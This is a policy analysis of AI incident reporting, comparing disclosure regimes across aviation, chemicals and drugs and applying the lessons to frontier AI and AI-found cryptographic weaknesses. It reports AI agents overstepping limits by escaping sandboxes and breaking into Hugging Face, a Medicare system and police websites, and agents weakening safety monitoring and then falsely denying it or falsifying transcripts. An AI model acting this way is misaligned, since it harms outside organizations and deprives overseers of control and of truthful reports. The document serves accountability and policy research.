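In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends largely on which model was responsible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the AI Act's reporting duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale. But GPT-5.6 was for sale, and OpenAI's report describes GPT-5.6 agents running code on a Hugging Face server and copying some private data. OpenAI could argue that the version it tested, with fewer safeguards, was not the product it sold. If accepted,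 that argument would let a developer avoid reporting by turning off the safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act would have made the most difference before the attack. The bill would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control, but it does not define the term, so the deadline is uncertain. If the agents' unauthorized internet access in May counted, OpenAI would have had to report it around May 29, six weeks before the break-in. If only the takeover that staff found on July 5 counted, the deadline would have been July 8, three days before the break-in. A regulator might have done nothing in three days, but six weeks would have allowed time to ask why the tests were continuing.

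The federal deadline for reporting the Medicare incident would have been August 15 at the latest. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, so a company that waited until September 10 could have owed up to $26 million. Even a prompt report would have gone to the US government rather than the Australian government. All four sets of rules direct reports to a regulator, which would then have to pass the warning to the organization whose system the agent had entered.

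Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office the Hugging Face escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet the sponsors' summary provides for sending incident reports to the government, not for publishing them.

Older American laws barely cover either event. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and that state laws require notice when certain personal information leaks. If a test reveals alarming behavior but causes neither kind of incident, the developer may have no clear duty to tell the public.

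### What followed

On August 4, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, writing that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

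That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, where agents downloaded private code. It might cover the Medicare breach, if the files counted as confidential. It would not cover incidents in which agents took control only of OpenAI's own systems, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, because no third party was involved. The proposal would improve reporting of harm to other organizations but leave out some of the most useful warnings.

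In September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorization or evaded oversight. Fortune reported that by October 16 the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

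CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission can act against a company that misrepresents its product's safety, for example by concealing a known weakness, but this power does not create a routine duty to report incidents.

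On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even if the state loses, the suit could force OpenAI to disclose internal records, as happened in the DuPont case. These could include messages from May and June that METR's inquiry did not cover.

### How much of the openness was voluntary

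No American law required OpenAI to publish its technical report or invite METR. The report contains facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered, including that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI had also announced on July 20 that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted material on a public website. Nobody outside the company appears to have exposed that case first.

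Most of OpenAI's disclosures came after others had exposed its agents' activity. Hugging Face had already announced the July attack, and journalists had already connected OpenAI with the German wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune. OpenAI later published many such cases on its own schedule, while several governments were investigating it. The Medicare breach is the strongest evidence of voluntary disclosure, because OpenAI found the breach and reported it to an organization that had not noticed it. But OpenAI found it in a review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face attack.

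Exposure therefore probably explains why OpenAI began to look and publish when it did, though it largely chose how much detail to give. KQED noted in July that other companies' silence does not mean their models have stayed contained.

Between July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and September 9, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Constantin reports that California's law did not apply to the early incidents at Anthropic or to a similar one at Meta.

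On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police did not hear from Anthropic for about two months, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

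## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in encryption, but withheld nearly all the details. A full account of how to break widely used encryption would help attackers first, because they could use it immediately while everyone else spent years replacing the encryption. By contrast, a full account of how an AI agent escaped its test can help other developers contain their own agents.

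### What the companies disclosed

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of it relies on problems that are easy to set but practically impossible to solve. RSA, a common method, depends on how hard it is to find the factors of a huge number, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so governments had already begun replacing these methods with *post-quantum* ones based on other mathematics.

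On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in programmers' code. The companies did not name the affected methods. They wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency.

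The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

Anthropic had been more open about findings that did not affect systems in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES.

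On November 16 Anthropic showed outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It published the results two weeks later. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which some of those cryptographers had joined, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to the assessment, the new attack on current standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far from practical.

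It makes sense to publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones, but the public record will then understate the danger AI poses to encryption unless companies at least announce that they are withholding something.

### Conflicting warnings

The public first heard of the withheld findings on December 2, three days before the companies' statement. That day the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

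The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote in a calmer joint statement that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

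Both statements can be true. An attack that needs an enormous computer could threaten a few military secrets but not ordinary bank accounts. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them later, so a secret that must be kept for 20 years may already be at risk from an attack that becomes practical in five.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected methods in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030.

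Others speculated about which methods were affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve methods were affected. He then backed away from this and told people to follow the NSA's guidance, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken", according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Schneier added that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

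Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack needs far fewer steps than they had expected, even if the attack is still impractical. The best known attack on P-256 was supposed to need about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long three attacks would take on an imaginary computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

| Steps in the attack | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
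| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

An attack requiring 2^100 steps would be a remarkable discovery but would not yet endanger anyone, whereas governments could carry out one requiring 2^80. The public does not know whether the withheld findings are close to either figure.

Investors reacted before they knew whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures to prove that an owner has authorized a payment. Bitcoin was at a two-year low on December 3, according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026), an article about the Cloudflare chief's warning. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that cryptocurrencies had plunged that week while cybersecurity stocks soared. On December 5 bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether bitcoin's signatures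 were affected, so their statement gave bitcoin owners little reason for confidence.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Software researchers have long had to decide what to do with information that could help attackers. Their usual answer is *coordinated disclosure*. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets strangers read messages in a chat app:

1. The researcher privately sends the app's maker a description of the flaw and enough evidence to reproduce it.
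2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a repair, called a patch. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the researcher sets a deadline. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days.
4. The maker releases the patch, and the researcher publishes the details, often after giving users time to install it. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher usually publishes anyway.

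The disclosure deadline matters because the maker pays for the repair while users bear most of the risk of delay. Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to fix its broken cockpit alert, and a researcher who had set a date for publishing the fault could have made that plan much more embarrassing for the company.

Somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. If the chance of that is 3% a month, it reaches 31% after a year. The chance may be higher for the cryptographic weaknesses, since two companies made such discoveries separately within months. The companies may have found different weaknesses, but other laboratories with similar models could find them in the same way.

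Since 2025, Project Zero has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, about a week after it reports a flaw. It withholds the technical details, but users know that a problem exists and when they will learn more. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have not told users which methods are affected or when they will publish.

### A flaw that no company can patch

No single company can repair a weakness in a mathematical method. Every browser, bank, phone and car that uses the method has to switch to a new one, and two devices can communicate securely only if both support the new method. Some equipment cannot accept updates. Bitcoin owners have to move their own coins to safer addresses, but those who have lost their keys cannot.

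Private notice therefore reaches only a small share of the people who need it. A researcher could tell Cloudflare and a few other large companies that protect many websites, but telling every affected organization would amount to publishing the attack. Under a 90-day deadline, the attack would become public long before most of these organizations could switch to other cryptography. Without a deadline, the companies and the government could keep the attack secret for as long as they liked.

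Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get it without doing anything. But switching to it cannot protect messages that spies copied before the switch.

### The 2024 proposal for dangerous AI abilities

Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a version of this process for AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, can help people do harm as well as good. *Finders*, such as developers and outside evaluators, would report evidence of such a capability to a *coordinator*, a government clearinghouse. Reports could be voluntary or required by law. The coordinator would pass the important ones to *defenders*, the agencies and companies that can respond.

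Suppose tests show that a model can help design a dangerous virus. The coordinator could warn health officials and the companies that sell synthetic DNA, so they could tighten their checks before the model's release. Fixing the model alone would not be enough, because another developer might soon build a model with the same ability.

The events of December followed roughly this pattern, with the two AI companies as finders and the US government as coordinator. California's incident rule did not clearly require the companies to report a mathematical discovery, because it covers events such as stolen weights and injuries. Still, the companies may not have felt entirely free to stay silent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said they had committed in a White House accord to acting responsibly.

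The NSA is an awkward coordinator because its codebreakers could use the same weaknesses that its security staff want people to avoid. Soghoian notes that the US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but argues that the process favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, but people outside the agency cannot check.

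Cryptographers have started to organize an alternative, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members plan to advise on responsible disclosure and on communicating with those affected, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. They launched the group on November 29, after rumors of a breakthrough had spread but before the government's warning.

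### Whether to keep the secret

The case for withholding the method is strong. Once a company publishes an attack, nobody can retract it, and intelligence agencies and skilled criminals are best able to use it quickly. Ordinary users cannot fix the mathematics even if they understand it.

OpenAI considered limiting the research itself. The Information reported, in an article quoted in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), that the company's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The joint statement defended testing models' cryptographic abilities on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. The companies also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too, and that a less cautious laboratory might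 find the next weakness first if American ones stopped looking.

But secrecy also does harm. A hospital's computer staff cannot tell which systems to replace first if they do not know which methods are weak. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Cloudflare could start preparing after its private briefing, but a smaller competitor that was not briefed had to wait for the government's warning. Anyone who knew about the findings before December 2 could also have bet against bitcoin, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

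The secret has also been leaking. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). On the day the guidance appeared, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from such details that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be safe for now (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Nobody in government has confirmed this. By December 5 the rumors had gone from vague to specific, according to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026).

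Foreign intelligence agencies can read Valsorda's analysis too, so refusing to name the affected methods now protects the public much less than withholding the attack does. Official confirmation would still help attackers a little, because they would know that the search is worth the effort. But it would help defenders more, because if Valsorda is right, some organizations could move to the larger curve as a stopgap instead of trying to replace everything at once.

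### Who checked that there was no immediate threat

The US agencies assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies that made the discoveries also helped judge how dangerous they were. The NCSC offers some outside support, but it depends on American intelligence and belongs to a government with its own codebreakers. As Soghoian understands it, the academic experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. On December 3, NIST issued a statement expressing confidence, but Soghoian thinks that confidence concerned the lattice results that Anthropic had already published.

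Outsiders could check some claims without learning the method. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written about the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A company could keep the code secret and still show that the attack works by recovering a key that an outsider chose. Green added that smaller speedups are harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts often have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

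It is much harder to prove that a threat is *not* immediate. An attack that takes 40,000 years today might take a month after someone improves it, and the companies' own models could make that improvement. Judging that risk requires experts who can study the whole attack. The review group did this for the lattice results within two weeks. Some of its members could examine the withheld findings under a confidentiality agreement, provided they remained free to publish their view of the danger.

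For now, the companies' plans are some of the best public evidence. The companies do not seem to expect an attack next week, since they are waiting until 2027 to protect themselves. But they know the details and want to finish more than three years before Britain's deadline for its most important systems, which suggests they consider 2030 too late.

### When withholding has lasted too long

Known attacks would be a poor test, because a spy who decrypts a copied message leaves no trace on the victim's computer. If another laboratory published a similar attack, that would be a clearer sign, since the original finders would then be hiding details mainly from defenders. Another would be evidence that organizations were delaying the switch because they did not know whether the warning applied to them. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods, but operators may struggle to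 follow it if they still do not know which methods are weak.

The missing dates make any delay hard to measure. In the Medicare case, the public knows from government documents that 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without knowing when the companies found them. The companies could give those dates to a trusted outside body now and allow it to publish them later.

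The companies' deadline for replacing their own encryption, in the first half of 2027, is a natural time to reconsider the secrecy. After that, they will have little to lose from continuing it, while customers of slower organizations will still be exposed. If the companies and the government have not named the affected methods by then, they should have to explain why to someone who has seen the evidence.

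## How the regimes compare, and the design choices for AI

In five of the nine cases below, outsiders got the most important evidence only after a crash, a lawsuit or a break-in.

| Case | What the holder knew | Who heard early | What brought it out | What the recipients did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses at Washington | The FAA had radar records and staff reports of close encounters | Parts of the FAA; airlines saw some reports | A collision that killed 67 people | The FAA kept the helicopter route until after the collision |
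| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS had become stronger, and a test pilot had reacted too slowly to it | One FAA group heard about the stronger MCAS | Two crashes | The FAA let the airplane keep flying after the first crash |
| DuPont and PFOA | PFOA was in umbilical cord blood and local tap water | Neither EPA nor the residents | A farming family's lawsuit | EPA took more than three years to file a complaint |
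| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical released | Everyone, once a year | A 1986 law | Some companies cut their releases |
| Drug trials | Some trials had failed | The FDA, in most cases | Lawsuits, information requests and a campaign by reviewers | Independent researchers slowly corrected the record |
| Anthropic's pace of research | Internal data on how fast its models were improving | METR | Anthropic's invitation to METR | METR published its conclusions without most of the best evidence |
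| Frontier AI laws | Incidents and risk assessments | State offices and the EU's AI Office | Statutes | California decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify |
| OpenAI's agents | Agents had been escaping their tests since May | Some OpenAI staff | Hugging Face's announcement | States investigated, and California sued |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Some widely used encryption was weaker than people thought | The US government | A warning from the NSA | The NSA told operators to switch faster |

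The cases overrepresent failures of disclosure, because Congress does not investigate a defect that a company promptly reported and fixed. They are therefore better evidence of how disclosure fails than of how often it fails.

Companies kept quiet most easily when a rule let them judge whether a finding mattered. Boeing decided that its broken cockpit alert was not critical to safety, and DuPont decided that contaminated tap water posed no health hazard. The toxic release law left less to judgment. It required plants to report how many pounds they released, and thousands did so every year without a disaster to prompt them.

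Telling an authority about a risk was often not enough to prevent harm. The FAA had heard about the confusing clearances before the 1974 crash near Dulles, and about the helicopter route before the 2025 collision. The cryptographic weaknesses are a partial exception, because two companies reported them before any known harm and the government warned operators before any attack became public.

### Where AI differs

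Test results go out of date much faster for AI than for chemicals, because a developer may replace a model within months. PFOA was the same chemical in 2013 as in 1951, so a study from 1981 was still useful when EPA received it 20 years later. EPA had still not published its yearly analysis of toxic releases 22 months after the end of the year it covered. With a similar delay, an AI regulator would be reading about models that few people still used.

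Regulators also have no agreed unit of AI risk, so nobody can rank developers the way a reporter ranks factories by pounds of benzene.

Most older rules require the main safety review before a product goes on sale. The FAA certifies an airliner before it carries passengers, and the FDA approves a drug before a company can market it. But AI agents can harm outsiders while their developer is still testing them. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never for sale, so a rule that applies only from release would not have covered it.

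Some AI findings are also dangerous to publish, as the cryptographic weaknesses show.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and for incident reports under California's SB 53.

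| Dimension | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Aviation workers to NASA | Mainly developers to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
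| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | The state knows it, but the public may not |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database without names | A yearly summary and possible lawsuits |

A *situation* is a hazard that has reached the outside world, such as a gas heater with a dusty air intake installed in somebody's bedroom. In a safety incident, an AI system harms outsiders, and in a security incident, outsiders attack the system. The Hugging Face attack was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. If a law sent safety and security reports to different offices, each office might learn about only half of an event like this.

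The policy goal largely determines the other choices. A system for learning needs many candid reports, so it usually includes a promise not to punish people. A system for accountability needs names, deadlines and penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, and they suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems.

Accountability can itself prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that make companies report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful.

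Learning systems do not always attract reports. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for rail and also had NASA run the program, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be just as hard to recruit, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, and AI developers' employees have almost no unions.

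AI therefore needs two systems. Companies should have to report serious events to a regulator, and employees should have a confidential channel run by a body that cannot fine anyone. The railroad program depended on companies agreeing to join, but this channel will not if the law protects employees who use it. But confidentiality will be harder to keep than in aviation, where a pilot's report is one of more than 10,000 filed that month. A report from one of six AI companies might be easy to trace.

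### Requiring tests

The cases support requiring developers to test, but not writing a detailed list of tests into law. A duty to report did not make DuPont study PFOA further, and Kolt and colleagues warn that such a duty may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously. Many of the files submitted under Europe's duty to supply data on chemicals were incomplete, but the regulator could see the gaps.

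Drug law suggests a way to show when AI test results are missing. Before testing a new model for dangerous abilities, a developer would file a short plan with the regulator. The plan would name the abilities, the result that would count as a warning, and how hard the developer would try to bring out each ability, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model could use. Afterwards the developer would file every result, including those from abandoned tests.

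Requiring developers to register tests in advance would make it harder for them to run a test under 20 sets of conditions and report only the most reassuring result. It would also reduce the uncertainty that protects silent companies in Dye's model, because the regulator would know which results to expect. Developers run too many routine tests to register them all, so the duty should cover only the tests they rely on when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally.

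A plan can still omit an ability that nobody has thought of, so the regulator also needs the power to order further tests. Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests in 2016, and the FRONTIER Act would create such a power for AI.

### Harm, near misses and behavior in tests

Researchers and the industry disagree about which events should trigger a report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI, takes a broader view than *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

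| GovAI's recommendation | The Forum's position |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | No specific position; tie reports to concrete thresholds or types of harm |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | The developer leads the response, with outside help where needed |
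| Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible | No specific position |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | No specific position |
| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | Protect companies that share information voluntarily |
| Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | Share lessons among companies, and build the capacity to respond |

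The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that serious ones would get lost. Vague definitions would also lead companies to report different things. And if telling a competitor about a weakness created a legal duty to report it, companies would share less.

These are good reasons for a precise rule, but they do not justify leaving out near misses. OpenAI's staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission about two weeks after the Forum published its brief. No harm outside the company was known yet, so the Forum would probably have let OpenAI choose whether to share that warning. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

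Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities since March 2025. The Forum writes that the agreement has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. Models from three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, broke into outside systems during tests. These incidents give little support for relying on sharing alone, though they don't prove that sharing failed, since some may have happened before anyone had a warning to pass on.

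GovAI points out that the public learned about recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and victims, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

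A short list of observable events would meet most of the Forum's objections. A developer would have to report when:

- an agent enters a network or system that it has no permission to use
- an agent disables or evades monitoring
- somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights

The rule would apply during training, testing and internal use, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would exclude behavior that a test was designed to provoke and that stayed inside the test, because researchers often provoke deception to study it.

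California's rule that developers must report stolen model weights only if someone is hurt resembles a loophole in some states' data breach laws. Those laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had taken the key. According to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

The number of reports should be manageable. If a company's agents complete a billion runs a year and one run in a million leads to a reportable event, the company would file 1,000 reports a year, about as many as NASA receives in three days. At 20 hours per report, the work would occupy about ten full-time employees. A large developer could easily staff this, but a startup with 30 employees could not, so smaller companies would need a simpler form. The true rate could be much higher than one in a million,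 which would itself be important for the regulator to know. Companies could then group minor events of the same kind into a monthly report.

Duplicate rules could cost more than the reports themselves. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread over 22 agencies. A single point of contact would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports of chemical spills, railroad accidents and other events, and passes each to the right agency. Wei and Heim did not fully compare costs and benefits, so governments should measure both after the first year or two.

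### Who receives what

Kolt and colleagues, whose lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, divide a developer's information into three categories. Details of *development and deployment*, such as training methods and plans for the next model, would go only to the government. Information about *risks and harms* (including test results, incidents and near misses) and *mitigations* (such as safeguards and security procedures) would go to the government, independent experts and other developers.

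If a model helped someone steal private data, for example, competitors would learn what the model had done but not how its developer had trained it. The categories overlap because a method for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a trade secret. Kolt and colleagues do not draw an exact line between them.

Other developers would receive information only if they contributed their own. This *reciprocity* rule would reward companies for taking part. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually if they participated in good faith.

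Reciprocity makes sense for general lessons but not for urgent warnings. Suppose a flaw lets agents escape from a common type of sandbox. A developer that had refused to join would not hear about the flaw, and its agents could break into a hospital that had no part in that decision. United's warning about the approach to Dulles should have reached every airline, including any that had never shared a report.

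The plan also leaves out two important recipients, the owner of any system an agent enters and the public. The developer should tell the owner directly, which took 83 days in the Australian government's case. The public should get the number of events of each kind at each named company, as it does for toxic releases, and a short description of each event once disclosure is safe.

Publishing company names could discourage voluntary reports, so only compulsory reports should include them. Kolt and colleagues would remove a company's name from some reports before sharing them with competitors and experts, but let suitable government agencies see it. They say these agencies need good information security, technical skill, the resources and authority to act, and independence. Few agencies have all four, which is a reason to send biological risks to biosecurity specialists and cyber risks to cybersecurity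 specialists.

### How fast

Companies often cannot explain an incident when they first discover it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that expecting a finished analysis by the deadline will produce unreliable reports or put unrealistic burdens on companies.

The solution is to require less information in the first report. Wei and Heim suggest an early notice that the company can correct later, and Capitol Releases describes proposed federal legislation that would work this way. The company could first report only what the agent did, when it did it, whose systems it affected and whether the danger continues. New York's 72-hour deadline should be long enough for that, with 24 hours for a continuing danger. Fuller reports could follow the European aviation timetable of 30 days and three months.

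The reporting period should start when any employee has good reason to believe that a listed event has happened. If it starts only when the company reaches a formal conclusion, slow managers can extend the deadline, as they could under the rule that applied to Boeing.

A short reporting deadline does little good if nobody is looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old activity, and Hugging Face could not at first tell whose agent had broken in. GovAI's proposals on preserving data and tracing agents address these problems. Because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts, developers should also keep records that the agents cannot alter.

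### Whether reports may lead to punishment

Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with little evidence to examine.

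The immunity that American pilots receive for reporting incidents would work badly for AI companies. A pilot who makes a careless mistake may die from it, so removing the threat of a fine does little harm. An AI company, however, can profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people. If reporting an incident canceled every penalty, a developer could skip precautions and avoid penalties by reporting the incidents that resulted.

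Kolt and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that take part in reporting, and GovAI would start with a trial. A sensible trial would reduce fines for accidental events that a company reported on time and in full. It would not cover concealment or repeated failures to fix the same problem, and victims could still sue. Regulators could also use evidence they found elsewhere, as the FAA can when a pilot has reported a mistake to NASA.

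If EPA's 1991 amnesty is a guide, lower penalties will get developers to disclose moderately embarrassing information, but regulators will still need audits and subpoenas to obtain the worst of it.

### Who decides what stays secret

AI developers should be able to request secrecy, but a regulator should decide whether to grant it, as the European Medicines Agency does with drug companies' trial reports. The regulator should receive the full text, rule on each request by a deadline, and make secrecy expire unless the company justifies it again.

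Some risk information deserves more protection than a company's commercial plans. Wei and Heim note that sharing a security weakness can help attackers, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. Developers should therefore share a method for breaking encryption with very few people. They can usually tell other developers quickly how an agent got out of its sandbox, leaving out details that would help someone attack a particular network.

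Government files can also leak. For the most sensitive material, officials could inspect the evidence at the company and take away only their conclusions. The Forum's members limit their use of what they receive to nine kinds of safety and security work, such as designing tests and improving safeguards. Governments could adopt similar limits, especially for agencies like the NSA that might want to exploit a weakness. But the risk of leaks is a weak argument against most incident reports. In May, OpenAI could have told a regulator that its agents had reached the internet, and the report need not have included anything useful to a hacker.

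### Who verifies, and who investigates

Routine checks and incident investigations are different jobs. For routine checks, the cases support using auditors whom the developer pays but cannot freely choose or restrict, and who must report to the government and the company at the same time. METR reached some unwelcome conclusions at Anthropic, but it worked only on terms that the company accepted.

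After a serious incident, investigators should not need an invitation. The NTSB does not need one, and it has no power to regulate airlines. Wei and Heim write that this independence makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because participants gain access to information about the accident. The NTSB also criticizes regulators. An AI regulator that had ignored an early warning about an incident would find it harder to investigate that incident fairly.

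The United States briefly had a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government officials and private experts. It investigated a flaw called Log4Shell, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 break-ins to Microsoft Exchange inboxes, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*. The board found that the Microsoft intrusion had been preventable and criticized the company's security culture, according to Lawfare. Having private-sector members evidently did not stop it from blaming a powerful company.

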